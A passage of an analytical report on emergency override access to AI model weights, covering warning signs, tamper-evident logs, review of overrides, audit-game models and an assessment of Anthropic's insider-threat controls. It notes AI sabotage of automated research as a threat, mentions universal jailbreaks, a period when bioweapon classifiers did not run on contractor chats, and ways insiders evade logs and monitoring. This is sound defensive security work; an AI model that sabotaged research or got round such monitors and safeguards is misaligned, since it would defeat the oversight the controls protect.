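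The order of events helps detect the first two approaches. If an engineer declares a storage emergency at 3:05 and the first read error appears at 3:12, somebody should ask how she knew. If the errors start two minutes after she entered the machine room, the door records matter as much as the disk's. To detect the third approach, the lab has to compare the files she declared with the ones she copied.

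Abuse is also easier to miss right after a real emergency, when the people who would check for it are busy. HagaZiekenhuis told the regulator that the work caused by the celebrity case had left it no time for routine log checks, and the regulator did not accept this. At the lab, the security team may spend a week on a break-in while override logs from the training cluster pile up unread, so someone outside the response should keep reading them.

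### Access that outlived its purpose

Access can also become dangerous through neglect. Microsoft's test application presumably had a purpose when somebody gave it permissions. At the Saudi plant hit by TRITON, the controllers' key was still in the position that allowed programming. Bistolfi and colleagues describe a mistake at Toyota that left data open to the public for nearly ten years without the company noticing. Of these examples, only the plant's key resembles an override, but emergency permissions can linger too, because access is easier to grant than to take back.

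Software that looks for unusual behaviour is weak against abuse of long-standing emergency permissions, because it learns what is normal from past records. A permission that has existed for three years is part of what it has learned. Bistolfi and colleagues make this point about permanent permissions in general.

The lab can avoid the problem by comparing current permissions with its written policy instead of with past behaviour. Once a day, a program lists who can reach which machines and files and subtracts what the regular policy and any open emergency allow, which should leave nothing. If an engineer can still copy sealed checkpoints on Thursday after an emergency that ended on Tuesday, that permission appears in what is left, even if she has never used it.

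### What each of them stands to gain

The people in these cases took medical records, private messages and email, not model weights, so any forecast of how someone would steal weights is an inference. The motives suggest that weights would attract more careful thieves.

Hospital staff who read a celebrity's record gain some gossip and risk their careers. After the breach, the hospital group sent all its employees a letter explaining the rules and the possible penalties. A warning and a real chance of being caught probably deter most people with so little to gain. The Google engineer, who lost his job, had a stronger personal motive, but he doesn't seem to have done much to avoid discovery, since the people whose data he read were the ones who complained.

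Weights are worth far more. At $72,000 an hour, a 54-day training run on the lab's 16,000 GPUs costs about $93 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. A competitor that stole the result would save much of that, but it would take a large legal risk and couldn't openly say where its model came from. A state faces fewer of these limits and may want the model for uses that have no market price. An offer of 5% of the computing cost would be $4.7 million, which could outweigh an insider's fear of losing their job.

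Logs deter misuse only if they name the right person. When an outsider uses a stolen account, the consequences may fall first on the employee it belongs to. At HagaZiekenhuis, staff who had logged in with a badge, password and PIN could use the badge alone at any workstation for the next four hours. Anyone who used a borrowed or stolen badge during that time would have appeared in the log under the owner's name.

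Curious staff and spies also leave different traces. Curious people rarely plan, and many of them open the same file without a work reason. A paid spy will probably have an incident ticket, a sensible reason and an approver who agrees, and may use the path only once. The lab should therefore rely most on records that the override's user can't write, such as the gateway's count of data sent, the disk's error reports and the staff rota. Against a thief who doesn't care about being caught, it has to rely on the caps and split keys that limit what an override can reach.

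### Warning signs

Some signs of abuse, such as the same engineer and approver repeatedly appearing together, need a threshold to avoid constant false alarms. Suppose a lab has 24 overrides a month, and six engineers and four approvers take turns at random. Each of the 24 possible pairs should appear about once a month, but by chance some pair would appear five or more times in roughly one month in fifteen. Five is then a reasonable number at which to look more closely. People on the same night shift will pair up far more often, so the lab should compare each pair with the rota before it suspects anyone.

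Monitoring should cap a session's data volume and also compare it with normal use. If repairs usually send about 5 megabytes of commands and output, a two-hour session that sends 400 megabytes stays well under its 900-megabyte cap but sends 80 times the usual amount. An alarm at 50 megabytes would catch it and still leave room for an unusually long error report.

Each sign in the table has common innocent causes, which will explain most alerts. Two or three signs on the same override are much stronger evidence of abuse than one.

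| Warning sign | Where the lab can see it | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An override without an incident ticket, or with one written afterwards | Override log and ticket system | A false emergency | The engineer fixed the fault first |
| No fault recorded before the declaration | Machine monitoring | An invented fault, or one the engineer caused | A new kind of fault that the monitoring misses |
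| The same requester and approver, over and over | Override log and rota | Collusion, or one thief using both accounts | They share a shift |
| Far more data sent than the repair needs | The gateway that carries the session | Copying weights | A large error report |
| Files or machines opened outside the declared repair | Session and storage logs | Private use of repair access | The fault was somewhere else |
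| Many different people opening one checkpoint | Storage log | Curiosity | A new model that many teams are testing |
| A new account, key or permission created during an override | Login system | An intruder preparing to come back | The repair required a replacement credential |
| A permission that remains after the emergency closed | Daily comparison with the policy | Access that outlived its purpose | A clean-up step failed |
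| A sealed account used outside a drill or a declared emergency | Login system | Stolen emergency credentials | A test that nobody announced |
| An override under the name of someone who is off duty | Override log and rota | A stolen account | A colleague called her in to help |
| A gap in the session record | The log server | Someone hiding what they did | The log server failed too |

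## Reviewing each override afterwards

Most of the lab's overrides will show none of these warning signs, but its policy still requires each one to be reviewed by someone who neither requested nor approved it. The reviewer decides whether the emergency was real, whether the engineer did only what the emergency required, and whether she copied anything she shouldn't have.

### What the record has to contain

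A reviewer can judge only what the system recorded at the time. *Monitoring the Emergency Access Session*, a training lesson for SAP's business software, describes a log that includes the emergency account, the time, the terminal and a code for the reason. The log also lists the programs the person ran and the old and new values of every field they changed. In SAP's example, the reviewer sees a supplier's house number and phone number before and after someone edited them.

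Logging old and new values reveals tampering, but copying doesn't change the original, so the lab must also record how much data people read. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a hospital where someone used one emergency-room employee's login to view summaries of more than 763,000 patients between late 2009 and July 2011. Her colleagues normally opened about 12,100 records in that time. The log also showed which terminal the person had used, and the hospital gave this data to the FBI.

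The lab's record needs these items:

| What the system records | Where it comes from | What the reviewer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Person, hardware key and computer | The gateway that carries the session | The rota |
| Reason and ticket number | The declaration | The fault the monitoring recorded |
| Commands and their output | The gateway or the command broker | The steps this repair needs |
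| Files and machines opened | The storage servers | The ones in the declaration |
| Bytes read and bytes sent | The storage servers and the gateway | Earlier repairs of the same kind |
| Settings before and after | The opened machine | The signed closure |

The system has to record bytes read and bytes sent separately, because an engineer can copy 2 terabytes from one machine to another without sending anything out of the building. It also has to save every script she runs, because a command's name, such as "diagnose", doesn't show what the command does.

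The reviewer should read the typed reason last, because a plausible one can bias how they read everything else. The reasons hospital staff gave also became uninformative with repetition.

The recorded output may include passwords or pieces of the weights, so the reviewer reads it on the log server and can't download it.

### Keeping the record out of the engineer's reach

The US certification rule for health-record software, *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, sets a useful minimum for audit logs. The software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and it must be able to detect an altered log. If it allows anyone to switch logging off, only a limited set of users may do so.

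An engineer who opens machine 412 is its administrator and can edit anything stored there. The gateway and the storage servers therefore send each log entry at once to a log server on which no infrastructure engineer has an account. If the log server is down, the gateway keeps the entries until the server is back up.

The lab can make later changes visible by giving every entry a fingerprint, a short number that software calculates from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

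fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, entry n)

Each log entry's fingerprint is a hash of that entry and the previous fingerprint, and nobody can practically find two inputs with the same hash. If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint and every later one change. The log server's administrator could recalculate them all, so the reviewer's team saves the latest fingerprint every hour on a system that administrator can't reach. A rewritten log would no longer match the saved fingerprints. This doesn't help with events that nobody logged, so the gateway also numbers its entries, and a missing number shows a gap.

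### Owner, firefighter and controller

When staff need emergency access to accounting systems, many companies already have one person use it, another approve it and a third review it. SAP's *Preparing Emergency Access Management* gives the example of an accountant who urgently has to correct financial documents from earlier periods. She requests a "firefighter ID", an account with elevated powers. The account's owner approves the request, and the accountant makes the corrections in a recorded session. The software then sends the log to a controller for review. Nobody can be both firefighter and controller for the same ID.

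At the lab, the custodian corresponds to the owner, the engineer to the firefighter, and the reviewer to the controller. Companies that use the SAP arrangement still get it wrong in several ways, and auditors look for these faults:

- Staff log in with the emergency ID directly and bypass the recorded session. SAP lists an extra check that prevents this among the prerequisites, but each company has to install it.
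- Controllers approve the logs of their own sessions. Despite SAP's rule, itelligence's *The Importance of Firefighter Log Analysis for SAP GRC Firefighter Controller*, a consultancy's guide, says that administrators have to apply a correction to prevent this.
- Nobody approved the access, because administrators can assign emergency IDs without a request.
- The log is incomplete. SAP can collect only what the target system was set up to capture, and it keeps no detailed log of emergency sessions in a web browser.
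- The log shows only the shared ID. SAP lets one person at a time use an ID, so the session times identify her, but the change history doesn't. In SAP's alternative design, people receive an emergency role under their own name.
- The stated reason and the work don't match. According to SAP PRESS's *Emergency Access Management with SAP GRC*, auditors compare the two after the controller has signed.

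NTT DATA's *What is the SAP GRC Firefighter Controller?* gives controllers a checklist covering whether there is an incident number, whether the firefighter chose the right ID and documented her purpose, whether her actions matched that purpose, whether any were fraudulent, and whether there was an emergency at all. An auditor can later get a report of the logs each controller approved, but it doesn't show whether the controller read them.

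### Who reviews at the lab

The security team should review overrides, because the lab's infrastructure team wants its runs restarted and the custodians gave the approval. When security staff open machines themselves during a break-in, someone outside the team, such as an internal auditor, has to review those sessions. The reviewer shouldn't report to anyone involved in the override.

An independent reviewer may not understand the repair. For example, a security analyst can see that an engineer read 40 gigabytes from a storage server without knowing whether a checkpoint test needs that much. She should be able to ask an infrastructure engineer who wasn't on duty that night to explain the commands, but she should reach the verdict herself.

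Some hospitals leave this job to a privacy office. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines staff data with the access log, so that the office can spot people opening the records of co-workers, neighbours or relatives. The lab could use staff data to review overrides by anyone who has resigned first, because someone about to leave has less to lose and will soon be harder to question. This is intrusive, so only the reviewers should see which overrides are matched to resignations.

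### Deadlines, and a trial of warning emails

A thief who kept opening sessions could take a compressed copy of the weights in 13 days, even under the emergency path's data cap, so a monthly review would come too late. The lab can have software check every record within minutes and have a person read it by the end of the next day, weekends included. It can also refuse a second level 2 override to anyone whose first is still unreviewed, unless the head of security agrees.

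Hospital staff who look at a record improperly and are not challenged often do it again. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees of a large academic medical center whom its monitoring system had flagged between January and July 2018 for opening records without permission. The center emailed 219 of them on the night of the access to say that it had noticed and that unauthorized access is a privacy violation, and it sent nothing to the other 225.

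Four of the warned employees (2%) committed another violation by the end of July, compared with 90 of the others (40%). Those 90 people committed 326 repeat violations, 88 of them within ten days of the first.

The difference is very large, but the report of the trial has some oddities. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized, yet they write that the 219 were "randomly selected". Their paragraph on statistics describes a comparison of Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, and presumably comes from another paper. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. If the selection was random, none of this would easily explain a gap of 2% against 40%.

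The emails worked even though nobody was disciplined until the trial ended, probably because they told people that somebody was watching. The lab could send everyone who uses an override a short summary the same night: "You opened machine 412 at 02:10 and sent 6 megabytes. A reviewer will read the session tomorrow." If someone else had used an engineer's account, she would learn of it within hours, provided the message went to her phone and not only to a mailbox that the thief could also open.

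The summary should look the same whether or not the software flagged the session. An email that mentions a suspicion could stop a curious employee, but it would also warn a spy, who could then destroy evidence or leave.

### Possible verdicts

In SAP's workflow, the controller can approve a log, ask the firefighter for more information or forward the log. The lab's reviewers need more options, because a reviewer who can only approve a log or keep asking questions will tend to approve it.

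| Verdict | What the reviewer found | What the lab does next |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | A real fault, and nothing beyond the repair | Closes the case |
| Avoidable | A real fault that the normal route should have handled | Changes the rota, the tools or the work |
| Mistake | An honest misjudgement, such as opening the wrong machine | Fixes whatever misled her, without a penalty |
| Unexplained | Records that don't settle the question | Suspends her override rights while the security team investigates |
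| Misuse | Access for another purpose | Starts disciplinary or legal action and treats everything she could reach as copied |

"Unexplained" is an uncomfortable verdict to give a colleague, but without it reviewers would mark doubtful cases "justified". To keep the verdict from becoming a punishment, the lab should set a deadline of a few days for the investigation. Reviewers should also judge an engineer by what she knew when she used the override. Similarly, the NRC promised to punish only unreasonable departures from a plant's licence.

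### Software that explains ordinary accesses

Hospitals can't review every access to patient records, so researchers have looked for ways to set aside those with an obvious reason. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011, *Explanation-Based Auditing*) used a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, covering more than 4.5 million accesses. Their software searches the hospital's database for a chain of records linking the patient to the employee. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explains why the doctor opened her record.

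Four simple explanations (an appointment, a visit, a document the doctor wrote, or an earlier access by the same person) covered 90% of the log. Repeat accesses made up most of that. The other three explanations covered only about 11% of first-time accesses, because the database linked patients to doctors but not to the nurses who worked with them. Fabbri and LeFevre then had the software infer working groups from who opened the same records. With these groups added, the software explained over 94% of all accesses on the last day of the week.

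At that rate, about 270,000 accesses a week would be left for people to examine. Many of them would be innocent, since the departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a nursing service that helps with drips all over the hospital. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2012) later added the patient's diagnosis as a possible reason for an access. The compliance officer then reviews by hand whatever the software can't explain. By 2017 Fabbri had started a company to sell the method, and he claimed in his slides in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) that it filters out 95–99% of accesses.

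The method can also count misuse as explained. Fabbri and LeFevre tested it with invented accesses that paired random staff with random patients. With working groups included, more than 90% of the first-time accesses that the software explained were real, but this fell to 66% when they added data on medicines, laboratory tests and X-rays. Real snooping is harder to detect than these random pairings, because snoopers often look up a colleague or someone on their own ward. Once someone has opened a record, the software also counts their next visit to it as explained. In the email trial, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the first violation, so the software would have counted nearly all of them as explained.

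Other software looks for suspicious patterns, such as an employee opening a relative's record. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, applied such rules to eight million accesses from one week. Depending on the rule, five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the flagged accesses, so combining the two methods saves some work but leaves most flags unexplained.

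The lab can explain its ordinary reads of the weights by matching them to the job scheduler's records. Suppose a run restarts eight times a day and each of its 2,000 machines then loads its part of the checkpoint. Software can match each of those 16,000 daily reads to a restart and show a person only the reads without a match. The lab shouldn't excuse a read because the same account has read the file before.

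### Eleven flags, one of them real

Suppose the lab's fixes bring its overrides down to 200 a year, one of which is dishonest. Screening software catches dishonest overrides 90% of the time, and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The expected number of flags is

0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 199 = 0.9 + 9.95 = 10.85

Of these roughly 11 flags, about 8% (0.9 / 10.85) are real. The software correctly clears 95% of honest overrides, but these so outnumber the dishonest ones that about eleven out of twelve flags are on honest overrides.

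If the software caught every dishonest override, the share of flagged overrides that are dishonest would rise only to 9%. Cutting wrong flags from 5% to 1% of honest overrides would instead raise it to 31%. The lab therefore gains more from removing innocent causes of flags, for example by giving the software the staff rota, than from making the software more sensitive.

The same effect makes test results look better than they are. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, simulated 500 hospital sessions and made 99 of them suspicious. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85% of their flags were correct, so they wrongly flagged about 17 of the 401 normal sessions, or 4%. With the same error rates and one dishonest override in 200, only about 10% of flags would be correct. Tests on real logs, where misuse is rare,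 are still uncommon, according to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*.

Eleven flags a year is a manageable number for the lab, because investigating them takes about two weeks if each takes a day. Reading all 200 records at half an hour each takes another 100 hours, so a person can also read the records the software passed, and might find the one in ten dishonest overrides that the software misses.

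Vanderbilt University Medical Center can't review every access alert. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used the hospital's log of about 10.75 million accesses over 56 days, or 192,000 a day. Screening software that wrongly flagged 5% of these would produce 9,600 false flags a day. The hospital's actual rules raised alerts on only about 0.24% of accesses, but this still came to more than 26,000 alerts, or about 460 a day. Reading each for half an hour would occupy 29 people every day of the year. Yan and colleagues say most such alerts are false.

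A small load has a drawback too, because a reviewer at the lab might read honest overrides for five years without finding a thief, and by then she may be approving them on sight. The lab can test her by staging dishonest overrides, using dummy files and engineers who are in on it. If she catches nine out of ten in a year, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, so the lab needs several years of tests to support a figure like 90%. Even one missed test is useful, because the lab can find out which part of the record she overlooked.

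### Auditing as a game

Besides catching people, review is supposed to discourage them. Economists and computer scientists treat this as a game in which the inspector announces how often she will check and the insider then decides whether misuse is worth it. In the model of Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, the insider expects to gain

p(Uₐ − x) + (1 − p)Uᵤ

Here p is the chance of an inspection, x is the punishment, and Uₐ and Uᵤ are what the insider gets from the misuse with and without an inspection. Someone who has read a private record keeps what he learned even if he is caught, so both gains can be written as G, and the formula becomes G − px. Misuse doesn't pay when

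px > G

To deter misuse, the chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed the gain. Suppose a hospital employee would pay $100 to look at a celebrity's record, and losing her job would cost her $300,000. At HagaZiekenhuis, a given patient's record had a 1 in 4,750 chance of a random check in a year. At that rate, the expected penalty is $63, which is too little to stop her. If the chance were 1%, the expected penalty would be $3,000, and a rational employee would leave the record alone.

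Raising the penalty instead takes less of inspectors' time, but Blocki and colleagues also count severe punishment as a loss to the organisation, because a fearful workplace is less productive. Engineers at the lab who expect to be punished for any mistake may let a disk fail rather than use the emergency override.

The lab can also use the model to decide which sessions to inspect most closely. Suppose it can replay 40 of its 200 sessions in full each year, and a full replay always finds misuse. Of the 200, 160 expose little, such as sealed copies and server restarts, and a thief could gain $12,000 from one. The other 40 involve opened machines, and a thief could gain $75,000 from one. The penalty is again $300,000. If the lab picks 40 sessions at random, each has a 20% chance of being replayed and the expected penalty is $60,000, which is less than the gain from an opened machine. If it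 instead replays 12 of the opened-machine sessions (30%) and 8 of the low-risk ones (5%), the expected penalties are $90,000 and $15,000. Both exceed the gain, and the lab does only 20 replays.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) extends the model to choose which types of alert to inspect first, and tests the result on Vanderbilt's logs. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends it to several inspectors who can each check only some violations, as when one reviewer understands network traffic and another understands storage. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) studies employees who may raise their own access and face audits afterwards, and combines the audits with incentives to use that access carefully.

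Yan and colleagues add a warning at the moment of access. Suppose inspectors can check 20% of alerts, and a snooper gives up only if he thinks the chance of inspection is at least 40%. Without warnings, he always goes ahead. If the system instead warns on a random half of the alerts and inspectors check 40% of those, warned snoopers give up. The same number of inspectors then stops half of the misuse, but nobody checks the other half of the alerts. Warnings also scare off some honest staff, which the model counts as a loss. In tests on the Vanderbilt data, the scheme did better for the hospital than audits without warnings. The lab has few enough overrides to warn and review every time, so it would need such a scheme only for ordinary accesses.

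### When the penalty can't match the gain

The condition px > G fails when the gain G is very large. An insider who accepts $4.7 million for the lab's weights may lose a career worth $3 million to her. Even if the lab were certain to catch her, that loss would be smaller than her gain, so more inspections couldn't make up the difference. The prospect of prison changes this calculation for many people, but not for someone who doesn't expect to go there.

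Deterrence also fails when the lab can't punish the thief. If r is the chance that she is still within reach when the review identifies her, the condition becomes prx > G. With 90% detection, a 10% chance of reaching her and a $3 million penalty, the expected penalty is $270,000. If she has already left for a country that won't send her back, r is close to zero and even perfect detection would barely deter her. The same is true of an intruder using a stolen account, who may never have been in the country.

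A quick review raises r, because fewer people can disappear in a day than in a month. The lab can also lower G by limiting what an override exposes. Under the data cap, a two-hour session yields at most 0.045% of the weights, which no buyer would pay millions for. Without the cap, someone using a 10-gigabit link could copy the 63 gigabytes on one machine in 50 seconds, before any reviewer could act.

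### What review can stand in for

Review can replace advance approval when the lab can undo the damage. An engineer who makes a sealed copy at night exposes only encrypted files, and a custodian can delete them in the morning. If the cluster would otherwise sit idle for half an hour while the copy waits for approval, reviewing it afterwards saves up to $36,000. Later review can also be enough when the person on call disconnects a machine by mistake, because the machine can be reconnected.

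Reviewing an override afterwards can't replace the second approver, the data cap or the split keys when the override opens a machine with weights loaded, because the lab can't undo a theft.

An override still needs review afterwards even if a custodian approved it. When approving a login, the custodian knows only what the engineer says she will do, so a reviewer has to check the session record to see what she did.

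## Judging an AI developer's emergency access

A lab's reviewers work for the lab and judge one override at a time. An outside assessor, such as an auditor or independent evaluator, has to judge the emergency access system as a whole: who can use it, how often they do, and whether it has become a routine way to reach the weights. The assessor usually starts with what the developer has published.

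### What one developer has published

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its controls on human access to weights in several documents since 2024, so they give an idea of how much an outsider can learn. An assessor would ask the same questions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other developer.

In October 2024 Anthropic planned to end persistent, high-privilege access to its model weights. Staff would instead get temporary access with as few permissions as possible, after responding to a prompt on a hardware device, giving a justification and getting a colleague's approval. The plan also included decoys, such as fake model weights. Anthropic still has the plan on its policy page and describes it as non-binding (Anthropic, 2026).

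In its 2025 security report, Anthropic describes "two-party control" over access to its model weights. An employee who needs access authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This is just-in-time access with a second approver, and it is the normal route to the weights. The description doesn't cover what happens when the second person can't be reached or the approval system is down.

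Anthropic also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. Bypasses can include emergency paths and old programs that nobody has moved to the new system yet, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the list which kinds it had.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort to harden its defences that began in early April 2026. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. The post gives no count of the accounts with standing access before or after the reduction.

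That post doesn't mention emergency access. Neither does the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that took effect on 8 July 2026. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised to develop procedures for a security incident involving model weights and to run exercises for it. The governance commitments in the 2026 version no longer include this promise, although the company may still run the exercises.

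An assessor can't conclude much from a developer's silence about emergency access, because the developer may have an excellent emergency path, a bad one or none. Anthropic (2026) redacts the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. A careful company would also leave out details such as the location of a sealed emergency key. Even a detailed public description of the emergency path doesn't show that anyone follows it.

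In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments and planned to run some of its model-serving systems in such environments in the near future. An on-call engineer at home can't repair a machine on a network with no outside connection, so the company would need either people on site at all hours or a remote exception that undoes part of the isolation. An assessor should find out which one it chose.

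### When every responder is a "sophisticated insider"

The May 2025 policy included the ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), which was supposed to make the company highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights. Employees were among the possible thieves it covered, but in a footnote Anthropic divided them into two groups:

- A **basic insider** has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. The standard covered this risk.
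- A **sophisticated insider** has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access. The standard did not cover this risk.

"Sophisticated" here describes a person's access, not their skill. The words "can request" make the second group large. At the fictional lab, an engineer who may ask for two hours on one machine would be in the same group as an administrator with a permanent login on all 2,000. Replacing standing access with just-in-time access makes theft much harder, but it doesn't remove anyone from the group that the standard left uncovered.

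The custodians approve copies but never log in to the machines, so on a literal reading they would be basic insiders. Yet a theft through the normal route requires both a dishonest custodian and a dishonest engineer.

The weights still had some protection against responders despite the exclusion, because two-party control and automatic timeouts hinder a dishonest engineer as well as an outsider using her account. But Anthropic didn't have to show that these controls would be enough to stop a dishonest engineer.

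Before May 2025 the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the changelog, Anthropic gives two reasons for widening the exclusion. First, it thought the danger from chemical and biological weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) more likely to cause this than theft, so the few employees capable of theft didn't change the risk much. Second, it thought the danger from automated AI research was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing weights.

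The first reason holds for a thief who keeps the model to himself, but it is weaker for one who posts it online, because a single copy would then give many people an unguarded model. Having few possible thieves is reassuring only if each is very unlikely to steal the model, which depends on vetting and on the controls. The second reason is sound for sabotage by AI, but the exclusion also covered engineers with administrator rights on training machines, who can alter a model too.

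### How many people the definition covers

It also isn't clear whether the definition included people outside the company. In the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres. Habryka argues that a corporate espionage team at one of these companies could extract the weights if a senior executive approved it, and that the policy promised protection against such teams.

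Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments without exception. Another employee said the May 2025 change had put the scenario out of scope. That is true only if a cloud provider's staff can count as insiders. Habryka estimated that this reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he had asked had assumed 50 to 100.

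The staff member doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the footnote referred to access to the systems, authorised or not. Neither side had a count, and they didn't settle the argument, though the staff member said he would push for a clarification in the next version.

Habryka's wider question is the useful one for emergency access, whatever the footnote meant. A cloud provider's technician who is allowed to open a failed machine can reach it in an emergency without appearing in the developer's override log, so an assessor who asks only about the developer's employees will miss her.

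Anthropic's rewritten 2026 policy doesn't define an insider, so it no longer explicitly excludes responders. They still aren't necessarily covered, because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and the last version of the ASL-3 standard left responders out.

The strongest passage on insiders in Anthropic's current policy is a recommendation to the whole industry, which applies once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. By then, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that restrict contractors and all employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It does plan to centralise the logs of all critical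 AI development and have AI search them for, among other things, worrying behaviour by insiders, with a target date of 1 January 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

The research organisation RAND uses a different scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), with five security levels, each meant to withstand stronger attackers than the one before. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with the fourth level, SL4, for two of its more dangerous capability thresholds.

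RAND's SL3 is easy to confuse with Anthropic's ASL-3. A line from RAND's report, quoted in the discussion of Habryka's post, lists reducing insider threats, such as those from company employees, as a key goal of SL3. ASL-3 did not cover threats from employees who could access the systems. If a lab claims to meet "level 3", the assessor has to ask whether it means RAND's or Anthropic's.

### Access through a contractor

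On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had released the model only to a limited set of testers and considers it capable of dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source said the group hadn't used it for cybersecurity purposes, and backed up the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

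Using a model through a vendor is much less serious than holding its weights, because the company can cut off access. But according to Bloomberg, the group was still using the model regularly when its report appeared.

For an emergency path to the weights, how long misuse goes unnoticed matters most, because a thief with an uncapped link could copy the fictional lab's model in under half an hour. An assessor should therefore ask how long past misuse, or a staged test of it, lasted before anyone noticed, and how quickly the lab then reacted.

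A developer's safeguards can also miss contractors. Anthropic has classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Drawing on the company's August risk report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that these classifiers didn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. This gap in the classifiers involved no unauthorised access, but a control on the weights could miss contractors in the same way.

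### An assessor's list

An assessor inside the company can ask for numbers that the company wouldn't publish. Anthropic provides for outside reviewers to see its risk reports almost unredacted, and Anthropic (2026) says it has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access. Neither arrangement is specifically about emergency access, but either could cover it.

The thresholds below are examples for a lab with 2,000 machines. They apply only to overrides that open a machine or file where somebody could read weights. Sealed copies and login repairs expose much less, so they need a separate count. Monthly counts vary a lot, so the assessor should look at a full quarter.

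| Measure | Example threshold | What a worse number suggests |
|---|---|---|
| People with standing access to readable weights | None | The emergency path is quiet because nobody needs it |
| People who can open the path | 25, including contractors | Too many possible thieves and stolen accounts |
| Openings a month | 5 | Routine work goes through the path |
| Time open | Median of 2 hours, total of 40 hours a month | Nobody closes the path when the repair is done |
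| Openings reviewed by someone outside the team that used them | All, by the end of the next day | The team is judging itself |
| Openings for the same task | 5 a quarter, unless the lab has a dated plan to remove the need | The normal roles or tools are wrong |
| Last full drill | Within 90 days, with any faults fixed and the drill repeated | The path may not open when the login system fails |

The other measures are easy to misread without the first. A lab where 300 engineers can read the weights at any time will use emergency access very rarely, so its record will look excellent.

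The limit of 25 people comes from the on-call rota. The lab needs two engineers and two custodians on call in case one person is absent. If each person is on call one week in six, that takes 12 engineers and 12 custodians. If each person has a 1% chance of being dishonest or having had a key stolen, the chance that both groups contain such a person is about 1.3%. With 100 people in each group, it is 40%.

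The limit of five openings is somewhat more than a lab would need to trace numerical faults. If it had to trace a corrupted checkpoint every week or two, as Google did with Gemini, and opened one machine each time, it would have two to four openings a month. A count of zero for a whole year may mean that engineers used a route that nobody records, so the assessor should ask how the lab traced its last numerical fault.

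The median time should be reported with the total, because if four openings last an hour each and a fifth lasts 200 hours, the median is still one hour. Five openings a month would total 40 hours if each ran to the fictional lab's eight-hour maximum.

Five uses of emergency access a month take two and a half hours to review at half an hour each, so the lab can't cite workload as a reason for not reviewing them. For repeated tasks, the assessor should rely on the recorded commands and files rather than the reasons staff typed.

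A lab that knows the thresholds can meet them without restricting access as they intend. It can share one long session among several engineers to keep the number of openings down, or list only a few key holders while an unlisted senior role inherits the same permission. The assessor should therefore choose the quarter herself and work from the raw logs and an export of actual permissions. She should also compare the key holders with the personnel list, since some may have left. She can then ask for a drill at a time the lab doesn't choose.

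### Two invented labs

Suppose an assessor applies the list to two labs, each with 2,000 machines and a 2-terabyte model. Both limit each emergency session to sending 1 megabit a second.

| Measure | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| People with standing access to readable weights | None | None |
| People who can open the path | 24 | 30 according to the lab, 110 according to its permissions |
| Openings in the quarter | 9, or 3 a month | 186, or 62 a month |
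| Median time open | 1.5 hours | 8 hours |
| Total time open | 20 hours, or 7 a month | 1,488 hours, or 496 a month |
| Reviewed by an outsider to the team by the next day | 9 of 9 | 20 of 186 |
| Most frequent task | Tracing numerical faults, 5 times | Debugging stopped jobs, 131 times |
| Last full drill | 41 days ago | 14 months ago |

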